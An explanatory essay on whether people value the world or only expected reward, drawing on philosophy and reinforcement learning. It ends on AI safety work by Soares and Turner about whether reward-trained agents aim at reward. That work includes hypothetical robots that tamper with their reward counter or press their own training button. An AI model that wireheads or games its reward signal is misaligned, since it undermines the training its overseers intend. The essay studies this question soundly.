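# Do people value the world itself, or only the reward they expect from it?

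## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Most parents want their children to be safe, but philosophers and psychologists have disagreed for centuries about what these parents ultimately want. On the world-directed view, people ultimately want some states of the world beyond their own experience, such as another being's welfare, so a parent can want the child's safety for its own sake. On the reward-only view, people ultimately want only their own future pleasure or reward, and they want everything else as a means to it. The parent then wants the child to be safe for the relief and joy this brings, and to avoid the misery of seeing the child injured.

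The classical form of the reward-only view is psychological hedonism. Jeremy Bentham stated it most famously in the 1780s, when he called pain and pleasure mankind's "two sovereign masters". Bishop Joseph Butler had already attacked the idea in a book of sermons in 1729, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*.

The reward-only view claims that every ultimate desire is for reward, so a single exception would refute it. The world-directed view claims only that some ultimate desires are for things in the world. It therefore allows for people who pursue pleasure, such as the gourmet in psychologist Karl Duncker's *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving* (1941), who builds up an appetite in order to enjoy satisfying it.

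### Ultimate and instrumental desires

A desire is instrumental when a person has it only because they believe that satisfying it will help satisfy another desire. An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. The chain of reasons has to end in an ultimate desire, since otherwise it would run in a circle or go on forever.

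*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) adds a test for whether a desire is ultimate. An ultimate desire would survive even if the person stopped believing that satisfying it would serve any other desire. Suppose a mother became convinced that her son's safety would make no difference to how she felt for the rest of her life. If the reward-only view is right, her wish for his safety should fade because she no longer expects any reward from it, whereas the world-directed view allows the wish to stay. The test clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, since hardly any mother could believe such a thing.

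Garson points out that a desire can also change over time, from wanting something as a means to wanting it for its own sake. A stepfather may at first be kind to a child to please the child's mother, and years later want the child to do well for the child's own sake. So how a desire began does not determine what the person ultimately wants now.

### Reward, pleasure and predicted well-being

People often confuse reward, pleasure, and predicted well-being. Reward, as neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use the word, is a signal in a brain or machine that changes what the brain or machine learns. Food and money trigger this signal but are distinct from it. The definition doesn't require a feeling, so a chess program can receive a reward of 1 for each win whether or not it enjoys winning. Pleasure is any positive feeling, including "all joy, gladness, liking, and enjoyment" (Stanford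 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pleasure*, 2005). Predicted well-being is how happy or satisfied people say in a survey that they would expect to be if they chose a given option.

Reward can occur without pleasure. Signals from the gut about sugar and fat reach structures deep in the brain without anyone noticing them. In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2025) counts these signals as unconscious pleasure, but if "pleasure" means only what people feel, they are reward without pleasure. Predicted well-being can also differ from actual pleasure. A misprediction is a mistaken forecast of how much pleasure or reward an option will bring. It is not by itself evidence against the reward-only view, because someone who steps under a shower expecting warmth and gets scalded was still seeking something pleasant.

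A theory can even define desire by reward without being a reward-only theory. According to the review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that desiring something means that it is the object of the brain's reward system, and that pleasure is not essential to desire. Yet Schroeder's own examples of things desired for their own sake include that his father be happy, as quoted in *Reinforcement learning* (Haas, 2022).

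The reward-only view therefore comes in two versions, one about felt pleasure and one about the reward signal. Most people who ever lived had never heard of a reward signal, so they cannot have wanted it as such. The signal version must instead claim that whatever makes choices in the brain does so based on how much future signal it expects, and treats everything else as a means to that signal.

### Three claims that sound alike

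"Parents look after their children because it feels good" can mean any of these:

- (A) People ultimately aim at their own future pleasure or reward.
- (B) People choose the option whose contemplation pleases them most now.
- (C) Past reward formed people's desires.

Only A is the reward-only view.

A is narrower than egoism, the view that all ultimate desires are self-interested. An egoist can hold that people want wealth, power or respect for their own sake, while a hedonist has to treat these as means to pleasure. Garson finds hedonism the most plausible kind of egoism, because it is hard to see why anyone would want power that brought no good feeling. The world-directed view is broader than altruism. Butler gave the example of revenge, which aims at another person's harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism adds the wish that great works of art survive. Ultimate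 desires of this kind would refute both egoism and A without showing that anyone is altruistic.

People have long mistaken B for A. Moore (1903), in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, separated the two with the example of a glass of port. The idea of drinking the port gives Moore pleasure, and that pleasure helps to produce the desire. But he already has this pleasure before the port arrives, so it can't be what he is trying to get. Borrowing a phrase from F. H. Bradley, Moore said that people confuse "a pleasant thought" with "the thought of a pleasure". Moritz Schlick later explained both selfish and unselfish action along the same lines, by present pleasure in future prospects, according to the review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

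Carruthers defends the current form of B. When a person imagines doing something, the brain's valuation networks respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and that response drives the choice. In *Human Motives* (2024), Carruthers calls this a form of motivational hedonism, although it does not require people to believe that the chosen option will bring them pleasure later. The label can cause confusion, as can Carruthers's remark that the pleasure becomes part of the imagined event, so that the person is in effect thinking of a future pleasant event. That remark brings the view closer to A, but a person can find an imagined scene pleasant and still want the scene itself.

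A looser version of B is true by definition, so it has no value as evidence. Sidgwick (1907) observed in *The Methods of Ethics* that if "pleasant" means whatever attracts the will, "we desire what is pleasant" is a tautology.

Garson's own position, "reinforcement hedonism", is close to C. It holds that an ultimate desire can be about anything, but lasts only because it is associated with pleasure, either when it comes true or when the person imagines it coming true. The pleasure of imagining the outcome can sustain a lifelong wish for world peace that is never satisfied, or a wish for revenge in someone who knows that the revenge itself would be no fun.

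In a hypothetical case, a father's daughter is late home on a winter night. Years of relief at her recoveries and delight in her company have built up his concern for her, so C is true of him. He pictures her warm in the passenger seat, then alone on the road, and the difference between those two thoughts makes him go out to fetch her, so B is also true. His goal is to have her in the car. He would be appalled at the thought of taking a drug that made him blissfully certain she was safe while she was still out there. If he aimed only at his own future feelings, he should at least be tempted. The case is not evidence about real fathers, but it is coherent, and that is enough to show that evidence for B or C is not yet evidence for A.

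Some philosophers think C still makes concern for others less purely altruistic. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019), whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, count a concern for others that grew out of reward learning as altruism, but of a "non-classical" kind, because the person has it only through having benefited from it. This distinction matters little for the question here, since A is about what people want, not how they came to want it.

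### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how a learner can improve its behaviour by trial and error. At each moment the learner is in some situation, called a state. It takes an action, enters a new state and receives a reward, which in a machine is a number. Researchers usually describe the task as collecting as much reward as possible over time. That describes what the engineer is training for. Whether the trained system itself comes to aim at reward is a separate question, and it is the same difference as between A and C.

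Most states bring no reward at all. In Haas's example, drinking coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding is worth doing because coffee follows. The value function captures this: it is the learned estimate of how good each state is, counting all the reward still to come and giving less weight to reward that is further off. The standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rule for improving the estimate after every step:

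V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the learner has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. γ is the discount on future reward, and α sets how large a correction the learner makes. The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward the learner got, plus the discounted value it now expects from the future, minus the value it had expected before.

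Suppose grinding has a value of 2, holding a full cup has a value of 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The coffee-maker moves from grinding to holding the cup and gets no reward yet, so r is 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the value of grinding rises by a tenth of that, to 2.7. The next morning the error is 6.3 and the value rises to 3.33. If the value of the full cup stays at 10, the value of grinding levels off at 9, where the error is zero. The rule uses reward only as a number to adjust an estimate, and a learner can follow it without any idea that reward exists.

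The learner can use its estimates in two ways. It can act from habit, repeating whatever has had a high value in this situation before. Or it can plan, using a model of the world to imagine where different actions lead, as a chess player looks several moves ahead, and choosing the course of action with the highest expected value. The psychologist Edward Tolman found in the 1940s that rats build maps of a maze, which help them learn more quickly how to reach a reward, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. People can act from habit without picturing the result, so a father who buckles his daughter's seat belt without thinking reveals little about what he ultimately wants.

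Byrnes points out in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a planner also cannot query the reward function about hypothetical futures. It learns about reward only from the rewards it actually receives. So when it considers a future it has never experienced, it has to rely on its learned estimate of reward. The father has never taken the drug, and his horror at it comes from values he already has.

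How far this applies to people is partly an empirical question, though the firing of dopamine neurons does track something very like the reward prediction error. It is also unclear where an animal's reward comes from, since no engineer assigns it. Haas reports two proposals, which may both be right. Evolved mechanisms may turn sensations, such as the taste of food, into reward. People may also set themselves goals, such as getting married, and generate reward according to how close they are to reaching them. In the second case, the reward depends on a goal the person already has, which makes it hard to explain every goal as a means to reward.

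Two terms from this field have two meanings. In theories of perception, "prediction error" means a mismatch between the sensory input a brain expected and the input it got. An unfamiliar grey wall can produce this kind of error without any surprise about reward. Prediction-error minimisation is the theory that brains act to make their sensory predictions come true, not to gain reward. In reinforcement learning, "exploitation" means repeating what has brought reward instead of exploring, as when a diner orders the usual dish. Below, "exploiting known rewards" refers to this meaning. "Exploitation" on its own refers to other people, genes or institutions using a person's learning or trust for their own benefit. An example would be an army that trains recruits to love their regiment and then sacrifices their lives.

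### Cases that could decide between the views

A parent who pulls a child out of the road gets both a safe child and a feeling of relief, so both views predict the rescue. People usually feel good when the world goes as they wish, so ordinary kindness is not evidence for one view over the other. The informative choices are those in which the option the person thinks would leave the world better is not the one they expect to leave them feeling better.

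Two kinds of cases help separate valuing the world from valuing the reward expected from it. In the first, a person acts for an outcome they will not experience. Duncker imagined an atheist who shoots a dictator to save the nation, certain of dying and expecting nothing afterwards. Another example is someone who arranges a benefit and will never learn whether it arrived. In the second kind, a person gets the feeling or reward without the events that normally cause it. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine offers a lifetime of pleasant illusion, and wireheading triggers the reward signal directly, for example by electrode or drug. Tomasik (2014) suggests that some agents will avoid wireheading because they are clever enough to see that it would defeat their present goals, but admits that the argument is speculative.

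Hedonists have a reply to nearly every such case. They can say that the soldier who dies for her comrades looked forward to half a second of heroic pleasure, or that the devoted father was moved by the pleasure of his own good intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism objects that telling such a story gives no reason to believe it, and that a theory that can explain every choice this way may be impossible to test. The father also already has the pleasure of his intention when he acts, so a hedonist who explains his conduct by that pleasure has given up A and is defending B.

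A fair test therefore has to ask people before they choose how they expect to feel, or else make sure that no feeling can follow the choice. The first is difficult because people misreport their expectations, and the second because experimenters can rarely convince people that they will die before they feel any result of their choice. According to Garson, refuting A decisively would take a documented case of a person who wants something and anticipates no pleasure from it at all, and Garson knew of no well-documented human case in 2016. The argument against A probably doesn't need such a case. If people knowingly choose an option they expect will make them feel worse overall, for the sake of something else, A is already hard to defend.

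The evidence on such choices comes from philosophical argument, models of learning, surveys, and experiments on helping and the brain. It also comes from cases of people who gave up their lives or safety for others, and from AI systems trained with rewards.

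## Philosophical arguments about what desires are for

### Butler's stone

In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), Joseph Butler argued against the view that people value only the reward they expect. He distinguished self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular affections" such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love for a friend. A person acting from self-love wants outside things only as means to happiness, whereas a hungry person simply wants food. Butler argued that eating food would please people no more than swallowing a stone if they did not have "an affection or appetite to one thing more than another", so the pleasure of getting something presupposes a desire for the thing.

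The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of a runner who comes second in a race. She is happy if she wanted to be in the top three and disappointed if she cared only about winning, so her reaction to the same result depends on what she wanted beforehand. Many philosophers have found the argument decisive. C. D. Broad wrote in 1930 that Butler had killed the theory so thoroughly that he sometimes seemed to modern readers to be "flogging dead horses".

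Butler's premise can't hold for every pleasure, since a cool breeze can please someone who had no wish for one. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, therefore limits it to some pleasures, and in that form it is plausible. But it still doesn't refute claim A, that people ultimately aim at their own future pleasure or reward. As Sober (1992) objected, Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism is a theory of why they want it. Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson later put the objection as a pair of causal chains. Butler's evidence supports this one:

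desire for food → eating → pleasure

A hedonist can accept all of it and add a link at the front:

ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Something like the longer chain does happen. A neutral spectator at a football match may pick a side to support to make the match more fun. When that side scores, the spectator is delighted, and would have felt little if they hadn't wanted the goal. But they came to want the goal for the sake of fun, so Butler's premise and A are both true in this case.

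The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that if I have no desire to do a kind deed, doing it won't gratify me, so I can't look forward to any gratification until I have the desire. Tilley replies that people can expect pleasure from something before they want it, for example because someone they trust recommends it or because it resembles things they have enjoyed. A woman whose sister finds hospice work deeply satisfying may expect the same for herself, and only then start to want to do it. Butler's defenders could instead strengthen the premise to say that pleasure presupposes an *ultimate* desire for its source, but that assumes the point the hedonist denies.

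Butler's argument does remove one common reason for believing A. People generally feel pleasure when they get what they want, and some infer that pleasure was what they were after, an inference Tilley reports meeting often in conversation. If Butler's premise is true, some of that pleasure comes simply from getting what they wanted. A runner is pleased with her medal because she wanted a medal, whatever her reason for wanting it, so the pleasure that usually follows a satisfied desire is not evidence for A.

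Butler also concluded that a person with only self-love could not be happy. Happiness comes from enjoying the things one has an appetite for, and self-love supplies no such appetites. It can even get in the way, because people who watch their own interest too closely miss pleasures that others notice. Later writers call this the paradox of hedonism. It is a good reason not to live as a hedonist, but psychological hedonism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is a claim about what people do want, and they might want only pleasure and be bad at getting it.

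### "You did it, so it must have pleased you"

According to a famous story, Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion pointed out the contradiction, Lincoln answered that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. That may well be true, but leaving them would hardly have troubled him unless he already cared what happened to them. His answer leaves open whether he cared for their sake.

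Many people go further than Lincoln and hold that any voluntary act must have pleased the person who did it, simply because they chose it. One argument for this starts from the fact that everyone acts on their own desires. Butler answered that if a desire counts as self-love just because it belongs to the person who has it, then no creature could ever act from anything else. We would then need new words for the difference between a man who coolly calculates his advantage and a man who "runs upon certain ruin" for a friend or for revenge. A is a claim about what a desire is for, not about who has it.

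The word "satisfaction" can cause similar confusion. A person is satisfied when they feel content, but a desire is satisfied when the wanted thing happens, even if nobody feels anything. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate wish is for a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in the cathedral. He could provide for the party in his will, and if it took place after his death, his desire would be satisfied but he would feel no satisfaction. Everyone, including him, seeks to satisfy their desires, but A doesn't follow from this.

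Other people reach the conclusion by confusing A with claim B, that people choose the option that is most pleasant to think about now. John Stuart Mill wrote that it is impossible to desire anything "except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant". Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, writes that psychological hedonists offer their theory as an ordinary fact about human beings, not as a necessary truth, and quotes Mill's line as a possible exception. But Mill's sentence states B, because it is about what Moore called a pleasant thought, not the thought of a pleasure.

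Hedonists also appeal to simplicity, since their view offers one explanation for everything people do. On this view, people return a lost wallet to avoid guilt and say thank you to avoid disapproval. Simplicity can help us choose between theories that explain the facts equally well, but it can't show that they do. Hedonism isn't obviously simpler either. It needs only one kind of ultimate desire, but it has to assume that whenever people act kindly, they believe that doing so will make them feel better.

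Common sense suggests that people care about more than their own reward. In 1725, Francis Hutcheson thought an honest farmer would say that he loves his children "without any design of good to himself". The farmer would be sincere but could still be mistaken, because people have poor access to their own motives. Introspective reports also conflict, since at least one philosopher has reported finding only egoistic motives in himself.

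### The dog and the two buttons

In a 2022 exchange on an internet forum, one participant asked whether they valued real things, such as a dog, or only their current mental picture of those things. They considered a choice between two buttons. One makes the dog sad but makes you believe it is happy, and the other makes the dog happy but makes you believe it is sad. The case works best if pressing either button also erases your memory of the choice.

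Your later feelings about the dog will depend on what you believe, so A favours the button that leaves the dog sad but makes you believe it is happy. You might feel guilty as you pressed it, but the guilt would vanish with the memory. The other button would cause you lasting distress about a dog that was in fact fine. Anyone who understands all this and still makes the dog happy seems to care about more than their own future feelings.

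The participant who raised the case wasn't convinced, replying that you choose with the beliefs you have now. On this view, the case shows only that you prefer a high present estimate of the dog's future happiness to a high present estimate of your own future belief about it. In every decision, the participant argued, you are optimising your mental representation of the world as it will be afterwards.

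This is partly true. The dog's future happiness lies outside your head and hasn't happened yet, so you have to choose using an estimate of it. But using an estimate is different from wanting it to be high, just as a driver can rely on a fuel gauge without wanting it to read full when the tank is empty. Suppose a third button would make you certain, right now, that the dog was going to be happy, but would do nothing for the dog. You would press it if you wanted a high estimate, but not if you were using the estimate to look after the dog, because you could tell before pressing it that it wouldn't help the dog.

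Another participant replied that any creature that needs a model of the world to guide its actions cares about a real object by acting on an estimate of it. Ordinary behaviour often fits this account. An owner takes a limping dog to the vet, knowing that a bad diagnosis may replace a comfortable belief. Some owners put off the visit because they dread the news, and to that extent they are protecting their own peace of mind. Concern for the dog and concern for one's own peace of mind are different motives, and they lead people to act differently.

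Even if the rejoinder is correct, it does not support A, which is about what you hope to gain later. The rejoinder is about what goes on in your head as you choose, so if pressing the button for the happy dog feels best at that moment, that is an example of B.

### The stamp collector

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the same mistake with a story. Some philosophers find a robot, which they call the stamp collector, that always chooses whatever will leave it with the most stamps. They then learn that it is a computer program that has a few sensors and builds an internal model of the world. One of them wrongly concludes that the robot can't be collecting stamps, because it has no access to its real inventory, and must instead be trying to maximise the stamp counter in its memory.

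The philosophers test this by offering the robot either one stamp or an increase of ten in the counter, and it takes the stamp. It does the same when they offer to raise the counter by an astronomically large number, and then to set it to its maximum. The philosophers keep their theory. They decide that refusing the increases must score highly on some further inner quantity, which they call "stampyness", and later that there must be a second counter for "micro-stampyness", which the robot gains at the instant of choosing.

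Soares identifies two errors in the philosophers' argument. The first is to imagine a little person inside the robot who can reach the memory but not the world. The program has no more direct access to its counter than to its stamps, and it can steer towards a state of either one. The second is to explain one choice by appealing to another. Saying that the program picks more stamps because it picks a higher counter doesn't explain how it picks. An explanation would say that the program predicts how many stamps each action would lead to and outputs the action with the highest prediction.

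Soares accepts that someone could build a robot that aims at its counter, but adds that it would be more complicated, since it would have to predict how every action would affect the counter as well as the world. Simplicity therefore counts against the hedonist, who had appealed to it. Whether a robot aims at its counter can also be tested, because one that does would accept an offer to tamper with the counter.

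In the human version of Soares's story, the philosophers have decided that people maximise pleasure. When someone gives a large sum to charity, they conclude that giving must have been more pleasant than spending. When a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child, they attribute it to the "micro-pleasure" of choosing to jump. Soares stipulated that his robot collects stamps, so the story can't establish that people are like the robot. But it does refute the argument that we can care only about what is inside our heads because all our thinking happens there.

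### Reward as the thing people want

Carolyn Morillo argued in "The Reward Event and Motivation" (1990), and at book length in *Contingent Creatures* (1995), that all motivation rests on reward events in the person's brain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morillo held that people ultimately desire these events because they find them "intrinsically satisfying". On this view, people value the world only for the reward it brings them, and a parent wants a child to be safe as a way of bringing about an event in the parent's own brain. Morillo's evidence came mainly from studies of rats, which suggested that the brain's reward centre, the source of motivation, was also its pleasure centre. Morillo called the idea "highly speculative".

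Timothy Schroeder objected in 2004 that later experiments had distinguished reward from pleasure by showing that rats can be driven to get something without liking it more. On Schroeder's reading, the brain's reward centre can indirectly activate its pleasure centre, but the two are separate.

The argument also has a gap that no experiment on rats could fill. Even if the same patch of brain produced both pleasure and motivation, we would know what drives action but not what the action is for. William James compared this to a steamship, which burns coal on every voyage but doesn't sail in order to burn coal.

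In 1964, the philosopher Michael Slote made a similar leap from learning theory. He argued that if a person's concern for others dies out once it stops bringing basic rewards such as food, the concern was only ever a means to those rewards. But a desire can depend on reward to last without being a desire for reward, as in Garson's reinforcement hedonism. Slote's evidence would therefore support claim C, not A.

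### Reward as what makes something a desire

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue, as Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, that a person desires something for its own sake when their brain treats it as a reward, which means using it to drive a certain kind of learning. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment. His partner smiles, and Juan's brain releases a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again. So Juan desires the smile, or more plausibly the approval it expresses.

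The learning signal is in Juan's head, but his partner's approval isn't. By the same reasoning, a father whose brain responds with this signal to the news that his daughter is home wants her to be home. The signal makes his state a desire, but it isn't what he desires. A sceptic could object that a false text message would set off the same signal, so the father wants only to *believe* that she is home. This repeats the stamp-collector mistake. The father's brain has to work from representations, but they are about his daughter.

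The theory also explains why a mere tendency to act is not enough for desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds. He gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that he *wants* the radios on, and Arpaly and Schroeder can agree, because nothing in the story makes a playing radio a reward for him.

Another objection to the theory is that creatures without a reward system could seemingly have desires. Suppose visitors from another planet make plans, mourn their dead and risk their lives for their friends, but have no reward system in their brains. It seems natural to say that they want their friends to live. If they do, then desiring something can't be the same as treating it as a reward.

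Arpaly and Schroeder have a reply based on their method. They start with the things we associate with desire, such as trying to get something, and use science to find what in the brain causes them. Chemists learned in a similar way that water is H₂O, so a clear liquid with a different chemistry on another planet would not be water, even if it quenched thirst just as well. Likewise, the visitors would have a state that plays the same role as desire but isn't desire. That is hard to accept about a visitor who has just died for a friend. A more modest theory would say only that desire takes this form in humans and other mammals, leaving open what form it takes in other creatures. That theory is enough for the question of what people want.

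Pober accepts the general approach but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. In Pober's example, Homer remembers a chocolate bar from childhood. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them to please her host and loves them. If desire depends on the reward a person actually gets, Homer never wanted the chocolate and Marge had wanted frogs' legs all along, or at least something that they turned out to provide. Pober says that to desire something is for one's reward system to *expect* it to be rewarding. Timing supports this view, because desires make people go and get things, and the reward for getting a thing arrives too late to do that.

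Here, "expecting it to be rewarding" describes a state of Homer's reward system that sends him after the chocolate, much as your estimate of the dog's happiness guides your hand to a button. This differs from A, although it may sound similar, because Homer wants the bar and need not have any thought about reward.

So neither version of the theory implies A. Neither depends on B, because Schroeder treats pleasure as a reflection of changes in expected reward. A person who wants to do their duty feels a little better when they see signs that they are doing it, and this feeling is a by-product of the desire. C may well be true of many desires on both versions, since, as Pober notes, a cue for reward can become something a person wants for its own sake.

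### Pleasure as a way of seeing value

Peter Carruthers accepts that pleasure is central to every intuitive decision, but he rejects the view that people value only the reward they expect. Psychologists use the word valence for the pleasant or unpleasant side of a mental state, and many of them now think that people and animals compare options by valence. This lets them weigh things that have little else in common, such as the pleasure of honey and the pain of bee stings, on a single scale. Hedonists conclude that if valence decides everything, even someone who saves a life seems to do it for the good feeling. Carruthers (2024), in a short account of *Human Motives*, calls this a "new and powerful" form of their theory.

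Carruthers accepts the single scale but denies the conclusion, arguing that pleasure is a perception-like representation of value. The pleasure of tasting a ripe strawberry represents the taste as good, and so makes another bite seem worth taking. Likewise, the pleasure in the thought of saving a life represents *saving the life* as good. The rescuer acts because the rescue strikes them as worth doing, without needing to forecast how they will feel afterwards. So Carruthers affirms B and rejects A. Carruthers also accepts much of C, because an outcome that turns out more pleasant than expected raises the value the brain attaches to similar outcomes.

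Declan Smithies reaches a similar position in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* by analysing the concept of desire. Smithies holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it. This view is also close to B, and the thing you imagine is the thing you desire.

The argument against hedonism depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a good quality of experience, then choosing by pleasure looks like choosing experiences for their own sake, as hedonism claims. The main rival to Carruthers's account, imperativism, has the same implication. It holds that pleasure is the command "more of this!" and displeasure is the command "less of this!" Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward hold that "this" refers to the experience itself, so a hiker's fear of an approaching bear includes a command for less of the fear. *On Valence* (Carruthers 2023) argues that if pleasure and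 displeasure are the basis of all decisions, and are commands about one's own experiences, then people make every decision in order to get certain experiences for themselves.

The threat of hedonism would disappear if the command were instead about the bear, as in "Get away from that bear." But Carruthers thinks this command describes the urge to run, not the unpleasant feeling of fear. The brain's appraisal of danger triggers the two separately.

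In 2020, Barlassina replied to an earlier version of Carruthers's theory and argued that imperativism does better by Carruthers's own standards. Those standards require a theory of valence to explain what pleasure is like and how it guides people who choose by imagining the outcomes. A command seems well suited to guiding action because it is already an instruction to do something. Carruthers answers that in both theories a decision must come after the feeling and before the act, so neither has much advantage in explaining how pleasure guides action. Pleasure also reliably carries information about what is good for an animal, and Carruthers argues that this is why it came to play a part in decisions and learning. Imperativists would therefore have to add a representation of value to their command.

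Choosing by imagining outcomes looks like the harder problem for imperativism. If the view is taken literally, the pleasure of imagining a rescue commands more imagining, and a long daydream would satisfy it. An imperativist therefore has to explain why the command carries over from the imagined rescue to a real one. Even then, A would follow only if valence drives all decisions. Carruthers thinks it does, but someone who keeps a promise by reasoning from a rule may be an exception.

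In Carruthers's own theory, pleasure represents adaptive value, which comes down to the spread of one's genes. An adoptive mother's delight in her baby would then presumably misrepresent the baby's value, since raising an unrelated child does little to spread her genes. Carruthers can reply that pleasure doesn't represent adaptive value *as such*. The mother isn't thinking about genes, and her baby's happiness simply seems good to her. It still seems strange to count her love as a kind of error. But the argument against A still holds, because even a mistaken impression that the baby's happiness is good is still about the baby's happiness.

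Another challenge is that Carruthers explains desire by pleasure, when pleasure may instead be explained by desire. Heathwood holds that a sensation is pleasant when the person who has it wants, for its own sake, to be feeling it. This explains how a massage, a cold beer and the smell of fresh bread can all be pleasures although they feel nothing alike. On this view pleasure can't be what turns a thought into a desire, because the desire has to be there already. Carruthers objects that we enjoy finishing a tedious job without wanting the moment to continue or another such job to begin. This counts against defining pleasure as a wish for more, but it has less force against Heathwood, whose theory requires only that a person want the sensation while having it. Whether or not the objection succeeds, Heathwood's theory doesn't support the view that people value only the reward they expect, because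 it explains what makes sensations pleasant and allows for desires that involve no pleasure.

### Reward as evidence of value

The proposal in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk de Font-Reaulx gave in May 2026, starts from a puzzle about reinforcement learning as a model of people. Standard models use reward to correct the learner's estimates, and also treat it as what the learner is supposed to maximise. In people, it is hard to find anything that plays both roles.

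Simple inborn signals, such as those set off by food or injury, are well suited to correcting estimates. But if people also aimed at these signals, love and science would only be ways of triggering them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them directly. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, are more believable as aims. But people have to learn these goals, and learning needs a target. If that target is always a goal the person already has, we still have no explanation of where the first goals came from.

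De Font-Reaulx suggests that the inborn signal does the correcting, while people aim at a separate quantity, "basic value". They can't observe basic value directly, but the signal is evidence of it. Similarly, the brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree rather than the light.

The standard learning rule stays almost the same, except that an observation, o, replaces the reward, r. Under standard conditions, the estimates converge on the true values if o equals the basic value of each step on average, but not if o is biased. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 2, but its sugar produces a signal that averages 8. If nothing of value follows the doughnut, a learner who relies only on the signal will eventually estimate its value at 8. But people can also correct an estimate by thinking. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants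 a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less.

If reward is a signal that something valuable has happened, people who want the valuable thing itself have a reason to refuse wireheading. Bayes' rule makes this reason precise. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that pulling a certain lever does something valuable. She expects a burst of reward after 90% of valuable pulls and 10% of worthless ones. If she pulls the lever and feels the burst, the chance that the pull was valuable rises to 50%. Now suppose she knows that an electrode produces the burst at every pull. The chance then stays at 10%, because the burst is equally likely whether or not the pull was valuable. The electrode would be ideal if she wanted the burst itself, but it stops her from using the burst to judge whether she did something valuable.

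Many addicts know that a drug is producing the reward signal and crave the drug anyway. De Font-Reaulx compares manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. The comparison partly accounts for the craving, since an illusion still looks real to people who know it is one. But few people act on an illusion they have recognized, while addicts often act on their cravings.

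The proposal rejects A for the reward signal and doesn't need B, but it includes C, since past signals shape what people value. It doesn't fully support the world-directed view, however. De Font-Reaulx concludes that every motive aims at the same thing, expected basic value, and that nothing has "terminal or instrumental value full stop". On this account, a mother values her son's safety because she estimates that it has basic value. Her wish for his safety isn't a means to a feeling, but his safety isn't the final target either.

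De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and doesn't claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. If a man called Kurt organised his whole life around holiness, we could likewise explain everything he did without supposing that holiness exists. This definition risks making "people pursue basic value" as empty as "people do what pleases them", but the theory's account of misleading signals gives the claim some content. If a mother feels sure that her son is safe and then learns that a sedative caused the feeling, the theory predicts that she will stop trusting it and check on him.

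## Models of what a learner trained by reward comes to want

Most researchers who study learning agree that reward shapes what people want, but they disagree about what people end up wanting. A child who has enjoyed a lot of pizza might come to want pizza itself, or might want the reward it brings and treat pizza as a means to that reward. Much of the recent work on this question comes from AI safety researchers, who want to know what machines trained by reward will aim at. People are the best-known example of a learner trained this way.

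### Pizza, friends and reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that learners trained by reward don't usually come to aim at reward. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends, and the first bite triggers reward in your brain. A process called credit assignment then picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might include the thoughts that seeing your friends will be fun and that the pizza shop is nearby, and the routine for taking out your wallet.

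None of these thoughts is about reward, so strengthening them makes you keener on friends and pizza. If you had instead been thinking that the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, credit assignment would strengthen that thought, and you would act for the sake of reward more often in future. Turner accepts that a person could become a wireheader in this way. Even then, you would also have been thinking about the shop and the menu, and those thoughts would get some of the credit.

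Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it sounds like something anyone would want, and proposes "cognition-updater" instead. A trainer might press a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later learns what the button does, and could press it. But its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, and pressing the button puts no rubbish in the bin. If the robot could foresee the effects, it would even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would gradually train it to press buttons instead of binning rubbish. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for the same reason. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, can see that they wouldn't look after any if they wireheaded.

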